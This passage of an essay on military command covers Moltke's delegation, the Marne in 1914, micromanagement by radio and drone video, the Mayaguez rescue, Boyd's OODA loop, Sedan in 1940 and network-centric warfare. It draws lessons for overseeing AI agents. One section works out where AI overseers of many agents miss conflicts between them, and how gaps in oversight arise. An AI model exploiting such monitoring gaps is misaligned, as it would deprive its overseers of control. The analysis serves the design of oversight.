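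Moltke's nephew, also called Helmuth von Moltke, commanded the German advance into France in August 1914. He had seven armies in the west, and the three on the right had to wheel through Belgium together. He stayed in Koblenz and later Luxembourg, too far back to direct them, and left General Bülow, who also commanded the Second Army, to coordinate them. On 27 August he released General Kluck's First Army from Bülow's control. By then Kluck's men were exhausted and 140 kilometres from their nearest railway supply point.

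On 1 and 2 September headquarters heard nothing from Kluck or Bülow. On the evening of the 2nd, Moltke guessed at the situation and decided that the Second Army should attack while the First Army followed to protect its flank. Kluck had already decided to turn his army and strike the flank of the retreating French Fifth Army. He informed Moltke and his neighbours on the 4th. His turn put him in the Second Army's path and exposed the whole German right wing to an attack from Paris.

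Moltke ordered both armies to halt and told the Third Army to close a gap near Reims. Its commander had already decided to give his men a day's rest on 5 September and kept to this despite the order, and the gap grew to 30 kilometres. That day Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, a staff officer sent forward by Moltke, reached Kluck's headquarters. For the first time, someone put together the general situation and what Kluck knew and intended, but the French had already attacked from Paris. French and British troops then moved into the gaps between the German armies. Hentsch came again on 9 September, and his visit led to the decision to break off the battle and retreat.

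The German defeat at the Marne had many causes besides Kluck's decisions, including exhaustion and a headquarters too far from the front. But commanders who lacked information about one another were each deciding what would serve the whole force, and nobody was correcting them. The elder Moltke also had unruly generals, but he stayed close enough to rein them in.

Freedom of the same kind did much less harm in East Prussia, where Germany had a single army facing two Russian ones. General François, one of its corps commanders, attacked at the border against his superior's orders and without telling him. Headquarters found out when his artillery asked for more ammunition. He won, and nobody punished him. He led one corps in one army on a wide front, so his attack did not block anyone else's road.

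### Initiative or disobedience

The Prussian army never had a simple rule for separating initiative from disobedience. Sonnenberger, a German officer, derives a test from modern German doctrine. Subordinates need no special justification for choosing how to carry out a mission, but they may depart from the mission itself only if the situation has changed so much that their superior would have given a different order had he known, and there is no time or no means to ask him. They must still serve his intent and report as soon as they can.

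Alvensleben passes this test fairly easily, because his order to stay put assumed that nobody needed him further forward. Steinmetz fails it, because he had the plan, nothing had made it obsolete, and he hid his headquarters to avoid questions. Kluck is a harder case. He saw a real chance against a retreating enemy, but he could not know how his turn would affect the other armies, and he reported it late.

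Sonnenberger also allows a subordinate to depart from the superior's intent itself when an extraordinary opportunity appears that the superior had not imagined, or when obeying would destroy a unit for too little gain. That exception is not written into German doctrine, and an ambitious general could use it to justify almost anything.

The Prussian General Staff tried to resist the temptation, common in armies, to judge departures from orders by their results. In 1864, during the war with Denmark, Friedrich Karl attacked the fortified crossing at Missunde without waiting for the planned day, although Moltke had written that crossing there would be very difficult. The attack failed, but the General Staff's historians still praised the decision. By 1906 the staff's chief historian was warning against excessive initiative, and he wanted officers to learn to judge the larger operation before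 acting on their own.

### The schooling behind delegation

Delegation on this scale would have been reckless without common training. Future staff officers attended the same war academy in Berlin. They learned there and in exercises to write short, clear orders in the same vocabulary and to leave the details to the recipient. On staff rides, a senior officer took them over ground where a war might be fought and set them a problem, and they worked out what they would do with an army there. After 1866 the General Staff grew to 100 posts, and the corps and division staffs expanded too, so a commander in the field usually had officers beside him who had practised on the same kinds of problem as the officers at headquarters.

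A superior could therefore leave much out of an order, because he could predict roughly how the recipient would complete it. Königgrätz offers some evidence that this worked. Alvensleben marched toward the gunfire on his own decision, and division commanders in another of the Crown Prince's corps did the same without consulting him. The schooling made such choices more likely but did not guarantee them, since Bonin belonged to the same army and did not move.

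Besides relying on schooling, Moltke expected every headquarters to pass on the intention of the level above it, and superiors checked that subordinates understood the purpose of their missions. He gave the most independent tasks to the commanders he trusted most, such as the Crown Prince. He also sent able young officers to the front to report back to him directly, much as Napoleon had used his aides.

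Stahel points out that a Prussian officer's freedom was also fairly narrow, because training, tradition and an insular officer culture had already settled much of what he would think. This made delegation safer, since he was likely to decide as his commander would.

Shared schooling could also lead several officers to make the same mistake. Sonnenberger notes that Kluck's turn was a solution officers had already played through successfully in a 1905 staff ride under Alfred von Schlieffen, then chief of the General Staff. Major Kuhl, Kluck's chief of staff in 1914, took part. The solution he learned there failed when the French attacked from Paris. Copies of one AI model could be more prone to such shared mistakes because their training is identical.

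The schooling also did little to restrain ambition. Steinmetz and Kluck knew the accepted methods, but both preferred the leading role in a battle to a supporting one.

### How old was Auftragstaktik?

Historians disagree about when this tradition began and whether it was ever coherent. Robert Citino describes it as continuous from the seventeenth century to the Second World War. Stephan Leistenschneider, whose German study Stahel considers the standard work on its origins, dates it from the 1858 cabinet order and denies that it followed directly from Scharnhorst's reforms. Rosseels gives Scharnhorst much more credit.

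The regulations mostly support Leistenschneider's view. Scharnhorst's generation did create the schools and the staff, and the 1812 rules for skirmishers contain a small-scale version of the idea. But the army then moved away from it for decades, which is hard to reconcile with a continuous tradition. The drill regulations did not give company commanders freedom until 1888.

Even then many officers opposed it. Generals such as Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski wanted standard forms of attack, binding on the whole army. Modern rifles forced infantry to spread out, yet an attack still needed massed fire at one point, and they did not see how dozens of independent company commanders would produce it. Leistenschneider thinks the dispute was settled only after German officers had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905.

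Practice was uneven too. Marco Sigg studied how the army used Auftragstaktik from 1869 to 1945 and found little of it at the lower levels, where doctrine had promised the most. Senior commanders often claimed far more freedom than their orders gave them. In 1944 one German training officer said the right mix was 95 per cent adherence to orders and five per cent deviation. Sigg concludes that no single definition of Auftragstaktik fits all the cases, and Stahel concludes that it never had a golden age. An army that wants to copy the German model therefore has to choose which decade and level of command to copy.

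### The case against decentralizing as far as possible

Some American officers have wanted to copy Prussian mission command by pushing decisions as far down the hierarchy as they can. One US Army major defined mission command in 2015 as decentralizing authority "down to the lowest possible echelon". Lythgoe (2020), in *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, rejects this as bad history and dangerous practice. Moltke is famous for saying that no plan survives the first meeting with the enemy's main force, but Lythgoe points out that he also thought it a serious matter to abandon a settled plan without pressing need. In Lythgoe's reading, Moltke's planning created good conditions for subordinates to act, and the results of their actions then shaped the next plan. Lythgoe sees the same pattern in Guderian's crossing of the Meuse in 1940.

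Lythgoe mainly argues that a commander's intent stays useful for only a limited time. The commander and subordinates agree on a picture of the coming battle, which at first keeps their separate actions consistent. As events depart from that picture, each of them revises it differently, and their actions stop being consistent unless they talk again. He therefore proposes a repeating cycle in which the commander coordinates as much as the task demands and passes on his intent, subordinates act, and their reports let the commander coordinate again. The German right wing in September 1914 fits this argument well, although Lythgoe does not use the example.

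He uses Israel instead. In the Suez war of 1956, Israeli brigades fought almost independently, with little more than mission orders and their commanders' intent. They failed to support one another and often fired on their own side. By 1967 the army had given divisions and corps more control over their brigades, and it won decisively. The comparison suggests that tighter control helped, but Israeli aircraft also destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground in the first hours of the 1967 war.

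Lythgoe agrees with supporters of decentralization that American commanders usually control too much, because they distrust their subordinates or dislike uncertainty. Officers picked for brigade command score lower on openness to experience than other officers at the Army War College, who already score below the general population. If excessive control is the usual fault, supporters can reasonably reply that a call for more delegation may do more good than harm, even when the history behind it is wrong.

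His cycle also depends on reports getting through. Moltke's armies could not have sustained it in the last week of June 1866, because his only link to them was by mounted messenger. Subordinates in those conditions have to act on increasingly outdated information about the battle, and Bonin's corps lost more than three hours because he would not move without new orders. Leading German advocates of delegation had opposed unlimited decentralization long before Lythgoe. General Sigismund von Schlichting, one of the best known, warned in the nineteenth century against turning independence into an absolute law.

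## Micromanagement by radio and video, from Vietnam to the drone feed

At Königgrätz, Moltke had to send a rider through the dark to reach Bonin's corps. A century later, an American general in Vietnam could talk by radio to an officer in the middle of a firefight, sometimes from a helicopter directly overhead.

### Helicopters over Vietnam

In *Command in War* (1985), the Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld described a company commander fighting on the ground while his battalion commander circled overhead, with the brigade commander above that and the division commander higher still. Soldiers had once used the radio mainly to report progress, according to StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2016), but by the 1960s the White House could telephone a battalion commander in the bush.

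Van Creveld was at least as worried about the reports going up the chain of command. Headquarters asked for more information because they could now receive it. In what he called an information pathology, units spent more effort producing the information, staffs could not absorb it, and operations took longer to prepare as a result.

Van Creveld also drew a general lesson from it about organizations that know less than their task requires. They can either process more information, which means more channels and a bigger headquarters, or rearrange the work so that each part needs less information from the centre. He thought the second method had worked better throughout the history of war.

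Vietnam alone can't prove him right, because the United States lost there for many reasons, and a commander overhead could help a company by spotting enemy troops it couldn't see through the trees.

### The Mayaguez, May 1975

On 12 May 1975, twelve days after the fall of Saigon, Cambodia's new Khmer Rouge government seized an American cargo ship, the Mayaguez, and soon moved it to the island of Koh Tang. *Abandon Ship* (Hughes, 2016) follows the decisions of the National Security Council, the president's senior advisers on defence and foreign policy, who met four times in three days.

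During the third meeting, American aircraft found a fishing boat heading for the mainland. The pilots had orders to sink any such vessel that refused to turn back, but they did not sink this one because they saw what they thought were Caucasian faces on board. When warning shots and tear gas failed to stop the boat, the question went to President Ford in real time. He let the boat go, and it turned out to be carrying the crew of the Mayaguez.

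The pilots were the only people who could see the faces, and Ford was the right person to decide whether to risk leaving American hostages in Cambodia. The radio link let the pilots and Ford each contribute what they knew.

The Council then made poor use of what the pilots had seen. On 14 May the CIA's director told it that at least some of the crew had reached the mainland, but it went on planning to assault Koh Tang. A Pentagon paper had recommended waiting until at least the 16th, when the aircraft carrier Coral Sea would be close enough to launch the helicopters. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, proposed the 15th. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, objected that the carrier would not be there, then gave way, so the helicopters had to fly 190 nautical miles from Thailand.

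Washington chose the target and date of the assault but left most of the method to the officers below. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *After Action Report US Military Operations SS Mayaguez and Kaoh Tang Island*, the regional command in Thailand drew up the plan, and US Pacific Command in Hawaii approved it with minor changes. Mission command recommends roughly this division of labour, but the target and the date were both bad choices.

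The commander of the assault expected 18 to 20 irregular soldiers on the island. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated 150 to 200, with mortars, recoilless rifles and machine guns, but the estimate never reached him. The Cambodians shot down three of the first eight helicopters and badly damaged the other five. The plan had allowed ten minutes to land the whole force, but landing 131 Marines took three hours. Meanwhile the Cambodians released the crew, and an American destroyer picked them up from a fishing boat. Hughes counts 15 Americans killed, 3 missing and 49 wounded in the assault. Another 23 had died in a helicopter crash while preparing for it.

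CINCPAC's *The SS MAYAGUEZ Incident* (1976), a history by Pacific Command's staff, records that a shared voice link let decision-makers in Washington directly control events on the other side of the world. The link had no set procedures, so senior officials asked the forces questions as they thought of them, and unverified casualty figures reached the defense secretary's office. The commander in Thailand at first thought he would take direction straight from the Pentagon, and Pacific Command had to remind him that it stood between him and Washington. Meanwhile, the Marines on Koh Tang lost part of their communications when a helicopter crashed.

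The political scientist Peter Singer repeats a story that the commander on the scene received so much advice from Washington that he "just turned the radios off". Even if that happened, it does not explain the losses. The assault force most needed an accurate estimate of the enemy from higher command, and nobody sent one.

Lamb (2020), in *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command*, disputes the belief that civilian leaders have hampered the US military by interfering. He reviewed American operations since the Second World War and concluded that too little oversight had done far more damage than too much. According to the US Department of War, Lamb found that during the Mayaguez crisis the Pentagon did not pass on President Ford's order to fire on all patrol boats, because crew members might be aboard. It also cut back air strikes on Cambodia so that the carrier's aircraft could support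 the Marines. Lamb thinks Defense Secretary Schlesinger's decisions saved the crew and reduced Marine casualties, but Ford fired Schlesinger for insubordination.

### The tactical general

By the 2000s a commander could watch a fight as well as talk to the people in it. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) begins with a four-star general who spent two hours watching video from a Predator drone as insurgents came and went at a group of houses, then ordered the strike himself and even chose the size of the bomb. Singer calls such an officer a tactical general because he makes decisions that normally belong to officers several ranks below him.

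The general wanted to be sure because he would have to answer for any civilian deaths. But during those two hours nobody was doing the general's own job, which a captain could not do for him.

Singer's interviews include worse cases. Four generals told one battalion commander in Iraq where to place his units during a battle. A brigadier general in Baghdad watched a raid on video and told a special forces captain four levels below him where to put individual soldiers. In Afghanistan, three senior commanders gave one Marine officer conflicting orders. He followed the first commander's order to seize a town 50 miles away, although the second told him to take only the road outside it and the third told him not to patrol more than five miles from his base.

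Video and digital maps also misled commanders. During Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched al-Qaeda fighters cross a mountain and took them for Americans, because the plan had put Americans there. Video of the fighting also went to offices around the world, and staff officers phoned the headquarters during the battle for details to put in their generals' morning briefings. In Iraq a year later, General Tommy Franks saw no enemy near several American units on his digital map and berated his land commander because they seemed idle. The units were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against groups too small to appear on the map.

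These stories come mostly from officers who resented interference, and Singer does not count the times a call from above prevented a mistake. He also reports a former drone squadron commander's worry that lieutenants who learn that people at headquarters always know better will one day be generals with little experience of making decisions.

Micromanagement extended beyond video. The British Army found that its orders in Iraq in 2003 were more detailed than those of twenty years earlier. The comparison does not establish why, but the added detail conflicts with the army's stated commitment to mission command.

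### Why cheap communication invites interference

A superior deciding whether to step in weighs the chance of preventing a mistake against the trouble of intervening. Napoleon had good reason to leave a marshal alone with the day's fighting when an order took a night's ride to arrive. Radio makes intervening almost effortless for the superior, but the subordinate still has to stop and listen. Suppose each of the four headquarters above a company calls its captain for five minutes every half hour. Each caller spends a sixth of his time on these calls, while the captain spends two-thirds of his.

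Fear of blame also encourages micromanagement. A general who could watch a strike on video has to explain why he let it happen, whereas one who could not see it can say that he trusted his officers. The safest choice for a general with video is therefore to require his approval for every step, even if each approval slows the force.

General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, said in 2017 that the Army micromanaged its subordinates "all the time" and would lose battles and wars if it fought that way (Breaking Defense, 2017). He wanted leaders to accept some failure, which Nextgov (2017) described as easier said than done in the information age. The article also cited a Harvard Business School study which found that chief executives became more involved in daily business between 1986 and 2006, roughly as personal computers spread through offices, though many other things about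 companies also changed in those years.

Defense One (2017) goes further and claims that every improvement in information technology has led to more central control, starting with the telegrams that annoyed Prussian generals. The Prussian record doesn't support so broad a claim, because the army gave its company commanders more freedom in 1888, decades after it had adopted the telegraph. Better communication makes interference easier, but an army can still train and promote officers who refrain from it.

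An enemy can also make communication dangerous. CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, argues from the war in Ukraine that enemies find command posts mainly through their radio and network traffic. It concludes that commanders who keep sending detailed instructions will get killed, while those who can lead by stating their intent and saying little will survive.

### Flexive command

Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, object that mission command assumes a commander should delegate as much as possible, leaving only the question of how. They propose "flexive command," in which commanders first ask who understands the situation best and give that person the decision, so delegation is one method among several.

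Situational awareness is knowing what is happening, while situational understanding is knowing why it is happening and what to do about it. For most of history, only people at the front had enough awareness to understand a fight. Sensors and networks now spread awareness widely, and headquarters staff can detect radio signals and cyberattacks that a soldier cannot see. Understanding is still rare, and the person who has it may be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer thousands of miles away.

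Their history supports part of this. The Macedonian phalanx depended on keeping formation, so nobody inside it could make independent decisions. In the early modern period, Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus drilled their infantry to fire together, which placed more of a battle under central control and often won it. Hill and Niemi conclude that both central and dispersed control can work, depending on the technology and the enemy. They list what should move control in each direction:

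| Move control up | Move control down |
|---|---|
| Failure would have strategic consequences | Units must adapt constantly |
| The problem is hard and novel | Decisions must be fast |
| Mistakes are an expensive way to learn | Much of what matters never gets into reports |
| Only a few operations are under way | Many operations are under way |
| | Communications are poor |

By these standards, Ford was right to decide about the fishing boat himself, because it was a single boat, a mistake could have killed the crew or started a long hostage crisis, and he had minutes to answer. Decisions about the fight on the beach at Koh Tang were for the Marines and pilots there to make.

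The weakness of flexive command is that everyone involved may believe he understands the situation best. The commanders who mistook al-Qaeda fighters for Americans had excellent video and were sure of what they saw. Hill and Niemi admit that their idea gives few simple instructions. Lamb offers a more usable rule, that superiors should override a subordinate only when their wider view lets them see a danger to the whole enterprise that he cannot, and not because they once did his job and would do it differently. Lamb also argues that senior commanders in the Iraq war were too reluctant to make other brigades adopt tactics that had plainly worked for one.

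Hill and Niemi also expected that people would have to control groups of robots earlier and at a higher level. They reasoned that the robots would act so fast and coordinate so closely that a human officer beside them could not correct them without disrupting them.

### Can an AI overseer escape the limits of attention?

The headquarters van Creveld described failed partly because staff officers could not read all the information they had requested. A company running AI agents can add readers by buying more computing power, so it is worth working out how much that would help.

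Suppose 1,000 agents each write a million tokens a day. A token is a fragment of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, so together they write about 750 million words a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take 6,250 people, or more than six for each agent.

AI overseers are much cheaper, and they can provide more attention than anyone could have bought for a headquarters in Saigon. If each can read 10 million tokens a day, 100 of them can read everything for $1,000 a day, assuming a price of one dollar per million tokens.

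Someone still has to combine what the overseers find. If each overseer follows ten agents and writes a 10,000-token summary, the hundred summaries total a million tokens. A chief overseer could read them all in about two and a half hours, but each summary leaves out 999 of every thousand tokens the overseer read.

The omissions matter because of how the overseers divide the work. Suppose agent 12 changes the format in which a program stores dates, and agent 840 keeps using the old one. Each agent's work is sensible on its own, and their two overseers report no problem. The chief can catch the conflict only if both summaries happen to mention dates. Such a conflict is easy to miss, like the small enemy groups that did not appear on Franks's map. Among 1,000 agents, 499,500 pairs could clash, and only 4,500 of those pairs, under one per cent, share an overseer.

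The company could close this gap by paying for more reading. Comparing every overseer's share of the work with every other's would take 4,950 comparisons of 20 million tokens each. That is 99 billion tokens, or $99,000, a day. If each overseer reads 10 million tokens a day, the company would need 9,900 overseers to watch 1,000 workers. Searching for likely conflicts would cost far less, but the company would have to know what to look for.

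Rearranging the work can reduce how much an overseer must read. Suppose the agents work in separate areas and can affect one another only through a short list of shared items, such as the date format. If changes to that list make up one per cent of what the agents write, they come to 10 million tokens a day. A single overseer can read all of them and notice, for example, that agent 12's change will break agent 840's work. This arrangement doesn't suit tasks that can't be divided so cleanly.

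Van Creveld's objection that a headquarters cannot read all its reports therefore mostly does not apply to AI. His more general point still holds, because adding readers does not by itself combine their findings, and reducing how much each part needs to know about the others achieves more with fewer resources.

Cheap AI overseers could also recreate the tactical general. The people who run an overseer have careers to protect, and they may want it to approve every step so that nobody can blame them later. If an agent takes 500 steps a day and waits a minute for each approval, it loses more than eight hours. Each question from the overseer also takes up some of the limited text that the agent can keep in view while it works.

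Lamb's rule suits this case well. When the overseer and the worker are copies of one model, the overseer has no greater skill or experience, so its only possible advantage is having read something the worker has not. It has a good reason to stop agent 840 over the date format, but it should leave the agent alone if it would merely have written the same function another way.

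## Decision speed: Boyd's OODA loop and the German breakthrough of 1940

A captain who has to answer four headquarters loses time that his enemy can use. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, built a theory of war around tempo, the speed at which a force decides and acts relative to its opponent. He described fighting as a repeated process of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, now called the OODA loop. Boyd thought that a side with a much lower tempo ends up responding to situations that have already changed.

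### From fighter planes to armies

Boyd flew the F-86 Sabre in the Korean War. The MiG-15 it fought could climb faster and fly higher, yet the US Air Force claimed to have shot down 792 MiGs for the loss of 78 Sabres, about ten to one. In the 1970s Boyd attributed this ratio to two features of the Sabre. Its bubble canopy gave the pilot a better view, and its powered controls let him switch from one manoeuvre to another more quickly. After a few switches, the MiG pilot was reacting to a move that the Sabre had already finished.

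Later researchers estimated a much lower ratio. A 2008 RAND briefing put it at 1.8 to one overall and about 1.3 to one against Soviet pilots, who were better trained than most of the Chinese and North Koreans. If the Sabre's advantage was that small against good pilots, training explains more of the original figure than the canopy and controls do.

### Orientation and implicit guidance

Boyd's own briefing, *Organic Design for Command and Control* (1987, reissued 2026), makes orientation the most important of the loop's four steps, though most diagrams show a circle of equal steps. Orientation is the picture of the world through which people interpret what they see. Upbringing, culture, past experience and present circumstances shape it, and it shapes what people notice, decide and do. The American commanders who mistook al-Qaeda fighters for their own troops had the wrong orientation, so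 watching faster would not have helped them.

Boyd drew the loop himself in June 1995. According to Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean*, his sketch has feedback paths and a link he called "implicit guidance and control", which runs from orientation straight to observation and action. Through this link, people act without making a separate decision. For example, soldiers who come under fire drop to the ground and shoot back without first deciding to, and their sergeant looks first at a particular hedge because he would have put a machine gun there himself.

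Boyd thought whole organizations could work this way. When people with different skills repeatedly face the same varied situations together, they come to see things alike and then need fewer orders. He said the secret of such a system "lies in what's unstated or not communicated to one another". Prussian staff schooling had a similar effect.

He also wanted superiors to follow events without getting in the way. One of his examples is the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish, who in the 1967 war listened to his subordinates' radio networks and had staff officers in half-tracks trail two of his divisions, so nobody at the front had to write extra reports for him. Once, by listening in, Gavish corrected a completely false impression of the battle that was forming at a brigadier's headquarters.

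Boyd listed the Mayaguez affair among the failures of rigid, top-down command, and he complained that the usual response to such failures was to buy more sensors, satellites and computers. He also warned that quick and varied action without initiative and a common direction leads to confusion and eventually chaos.

### Sedan, 13–15 May 1940

In May 1940 Germany sent its main armoured force through the wooded hills of the Ardennes while the best French and British troops advanced into Belgium. The force had to cross the river Meuse, mainly at Sedan, and then drive to the Channel behind the Allied armies. General Heinz Guderian's XIX Panzer Corps, with three armoured divisions, reached the river on the evening of 12 May and crossed the next afternoon. The French had expected him to spend days bringing up heavy artillery, but he used bombers instead. By his own account, his staff had no time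 to write new orders, so they reused the orders from an earlier war game and changed the times.

The French army had planned for "methodical battle", in which central headquarters would direct massed artillery and move the infantry forward step by step. This approach needed telephones and couriers more than radios. According to Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat*, the army spent 0.15 per cent of its budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939. The historian Robert Doughty argues that this system left commanders poorly prepared for the unexpected. Reports also travelled slowly. Further north, Germans under Erwin Rommel crossed the Meuse before midnight on 12 May, and the French corps commander learned of it at seven the next morning, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail*.

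At Sedan, General Lafontaine received troops for a counterattack at seven in the evening on 13 May, but he did not order the attack until nine hours later. For most of that time, the Germans who had crossed the river were infantry without tanks. German tanks began crossing by bridge in the morning and met his near the village of Bulson. Chemins de mémoire, the French government's site on military history, records that one French tank battalion retreated after two hours, while others that were ready to fight received no orders.

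A much stronger force stood behind Lafontaine. General Flavigny had an armoured division under General Brocard, a motorized infantry division and cavalry, with about 300 tanks in all. Weapons and Warfare's *Second Army Attempts an Operational Counterattack* gives the hours on 14 May:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:00 | Flavigny tells Brocard to attack that morning, and Brocard asks for another day |
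| 08:00–09:00 | Brocard's order reaches his own headquarters |
| 11:00–13:00 | Brocard passes the order to his units |
| 13:00 | The first tanks set off |
| 17:30 | The force is ready to attack |
| Evening | Flavigny cancels the attack |

Slow orders caused only part of the delay. Brocard had said that his tanks needed 9 to 12 hours to refuel, drive up to 18 kilometres and refuel again. Counting from five in the morning, they would have been ready between two and five in the afternoon even if every order had arrived instantly. Slow communication therefore added between half an hour and three and a half hours. Refuelling took so long partly because the French had designed their tanks to keep pace with infantry. The heavy Char B could run for only about two hours on difficult ground before refuelling.

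The delay happened to help the French, because by late afternoon two German armoured divisions had turned west, the third had not yet arrived, and essentially one infantry regiment was guarding the bridgehead against an attack from the south. Flavigny called off the attack because fleeing soldiers had told him hundreds or thousands of German tanks were coming. A quicker decision based on those reports would have been just as wrong.

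Flavigny's orders gave him an excuse. General Huntziger, the army commander, had told him to seal off the German breakthrough and then counterattack. Sealing it off meant spreading out tanks that he needed to keep together for the counterattack, and Flavigny spread them along 20 kilometres of front.

On 15 May General Georges, who commanded the north-eastern front, demanded action, and his demand reached Flavigny as an order only an hour and a quarter later. By then Flavigny's officers did not always know where their tanks were, and most radios had failed because nobody had had time to recharge the batteries. Flavigny postponed the attack twice and cancelled it at a quarter past six in the evening. Two tank companies that had not heard of the cancellation attacked alone. German shells bounced off most of their tanks, and the companies turned back after losing two.

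### Guderian and the halt orders

Guderian had already ignored his superior General Kleist's instruction to cross the Meuse further west. On the afternoon of 14 May he sent two divisions west instead of waiting to secure the bridgehead. When he asked one division's operations officer whether to commit everything, the officer answered with Guderian's maxim about hitting hard with everything at once. The story comes from Guderian's memoirs, but it illustrates implicit guidance well.

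Weapons and Warfare reports that Kleist tried to stop Guderian on the night of 15 May and gave way after a heated argument. On 17 May Kleist halted him again because Hitler feared an attack from the south, and Guderian asked to be relieved of his command. A senior general settled the quarrel by allowing a "reconnaissance in force", as long as the corps headquarters stayed where it was. Guderian then ran a telephone line forward so that the high command could not overhear his orders by radio, much as Steinmetz had hidden his headquarters in 1870. A third halt, outside Dunkirk on 24 May, lasted two days and gave the British and French more time to escape by sea.

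*The Cut of the Scythe* (Rothbrust, 1988), a US Army thesis on Guderian's corps, found "endless friction" with the next headquarters up, but also leaders who fully understood their mission and their commander's aim. Guderian and Kleist both wanted to reach the Channel, and they disagreed more about risk than about purpose.

Kleist had a serious case against the breakout. One of Guderian's armoured brigades reported on 14 May that it had "no ammunition and no fuel", and Flavigny's tanks were within reach of its flank. A preface to a German edition of Karl-Heinz Frieser's history of the campaign, quoted in Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design*, credits Guderian's breakout with giving the attack its momentum. If Flavigny had attacked, historians might remember the breakout as the mistake that lost the bridgehead.

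### Is the loop a theory or a slogan?

The OODA loop is easy to fit to any result because Boyd gave no rule for when one loop ends and the next begins. After a victory, an admirer can say that the winner went through the loop faster. Sedan is unusual because historians have timed many of the steps. The times show that the French were slow, but also that their worst decision came from a false picture of the enemy.

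Sedan is also an unfair test of French tactics. Intersec (2024) cites historians who blame the defeat on French strategy, which had left Sedan weakly defended, rather than on tactics. In their view, the fairer test was at Gembloux in Belgium. French infantry and artillery using the slower method held off two armoured divisions there on 14 and 15 May, and retreated only after the defeat at Sedan had exposed their flank.

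Boyd's historical examples were also selective. In *Organic Design*, he quotes Napoleon, the Confederate cavalry general Forrest and the German generals Blumentritt and Balck on the value of speed. His only example of tight control in battle is the British disaster on the Somme in 1916. He leaves out commanders like Montgomery, who won at El Alamein in 1942 with a slow, carefully prepared attack. Stephen Robinson, in *The Blind Strategist* (2021), argues that German veterans and the British writer Basil Liddell Hart misled Boyd. The Marine Corps Association's *Operational Art and Maneuver Warfare* also criticizes histories that treat blitzkrieg as a deliberate German design and rely on Liddell Hart and on Guderian's "self-serving memoir".

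Boyd's defenders can reply that he put orientation ahead of speed, so the events of 14 May support him. Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013) also supports them. It finds that both sides had solid armies and sound plans, and that their performance amid friction and fog decided the campaign. This defence justifies using the loop as a list of places to look for delay and error, but it does not show that the faster side usually wins.

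Whether speed is worth a loss of accuracy depends on how long it takes to undo a mistake. Suppose a quick team decides in one hour and is right 60% of the time, while a careful team takes three hours and is right 95% of the time. Each team undoes a wrong decision and tries again. If d is the time to decide, p the chance of being right and u the time to undo a mistake, the average time to reach a right decision is (d + (1 − p)u)/p. When undoing a mistake takes one hour, the quick team needs 2.3 hours and the careful team 3.2. When it takes six hours, the quick team needs 5.7 hours and the careful team only 3.5. An agent that edits a saved copy of a program can usually undo its mistakes quickly, while one that sends payments or emails customers is more likely to need a long time.

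### What faster agents gain

AI agents can speed up the reading, thinking and writing in a job. Other steps may take as long as before, such as a laboratory test, a decision that every agent has to wait for, or a person's approval. The slowest necessary step then sets the tempo of the whole collective, as refuelling largely did for Brocard's division.

Suppose a job has ten steps of one hour each, done one after another. Agents do nine of them 50 times faster, but the tenth still takes an hour. The nine fast steps take 0.18 hours, so the whole job takes 1.18 hours instead of 10, which is about 8.5 times faster. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law.

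| Arrangement | Time for the job | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Every step at the old speed | 10 hours | – |
| Nine steps 50 times faster | 1.18 hours | 8.5 times |
| Nine steps 500 times faster | 1.02 hours | 9.8 times |
| Nine steps 50 times faster, slow step halved | 0.68 hours | 14.7 times |

Even infinitely fast agents could not make the whole process more than ten times faster. Halving the time of the slow step helps far more than making the agents another ten times faster.

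Adding agents can make the slow step worse. If that step is an hour of checking by a person, 1,200 workers at the old speed keep 120 checkers busy. At the new speed, each agent needs approval every 1.18 hours, so 1,200 agents need about 1,017 checkers. A company that doesn't hire that many has to let its agents wait, check less of their work, or accept hasty approvals.

Armed forces face the same choice. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, according to Richard and colleagues. They argue that a human operator's presence does not guarantee oversight, because delegation among agents gives the operator more to supervise and weakens his understanding of the system. They leave open how well people can supervise such systems and call the question a priority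 for research. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* cites studies in which operators under pressure often followed a computer's recommendation without examining it. Approval of this kind takes only seconds, but it defeats most of the purpose of asking a person.

Agents can use some of the waiting time to prepare. Boyd quoted the French staff teacher Bourcet, who said that a plan should have several branches. While a person chooses between two designs, agents can draft the next steps for both and discard one set once the person decides. Guderian's staff similarly gained time by reusing the war-game orders, which worked because the real crossing closely resembled the rehearsed one.

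## Network-centric warfare and the invasion of Iraq in 2003

Boyd complained that armed forces responded to failures of command by buying more sensors, satellites and computers. In January 1998, less than a year after Boyd's death, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser to the US Joint Staff, argued that such equipment would transform war if the services connected it. They called the idea network-centric warfare.

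Cebrowski and Garstka argued that linking sensors, weapons and headquarters lets units share more information and so form a common, accurate view of the battle, or shared situational awareness. The units can then coordinate with one another without waiting for orders, which they called self-synchronization. In their theory, such a force acts faster and does more damage for its size because it no longer has to pause while a headquarters gathers reports, makes a plan and issues orders.

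*Self-Synchronization, the Future Joint Force and the United States Army's Objective Force* (Costanza, 2003) quotes the conditions Cebrowski and Garstka set for self-synchronization. Units need a clear commander's intent and careful rules on when to fire, as they would under mission command. They also need to know a lot about their own side, the enemy and the surroundings. Moltke never had that knowledge, and the Prussian system was based on the assumption that he would not have it.

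Supporters also held that a network's power grows with the square of its membership, so four units have a power of 16 and five have 25. This counts every possible connection as a gain, although each connected pair may also have to coordinate.

Colonel T. X. Hammes of the US Marine Corps criticized the theory early. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, he objected to its promise of total dominance over any enemy and to its reliance on studies of business.

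### Evidence from exercises

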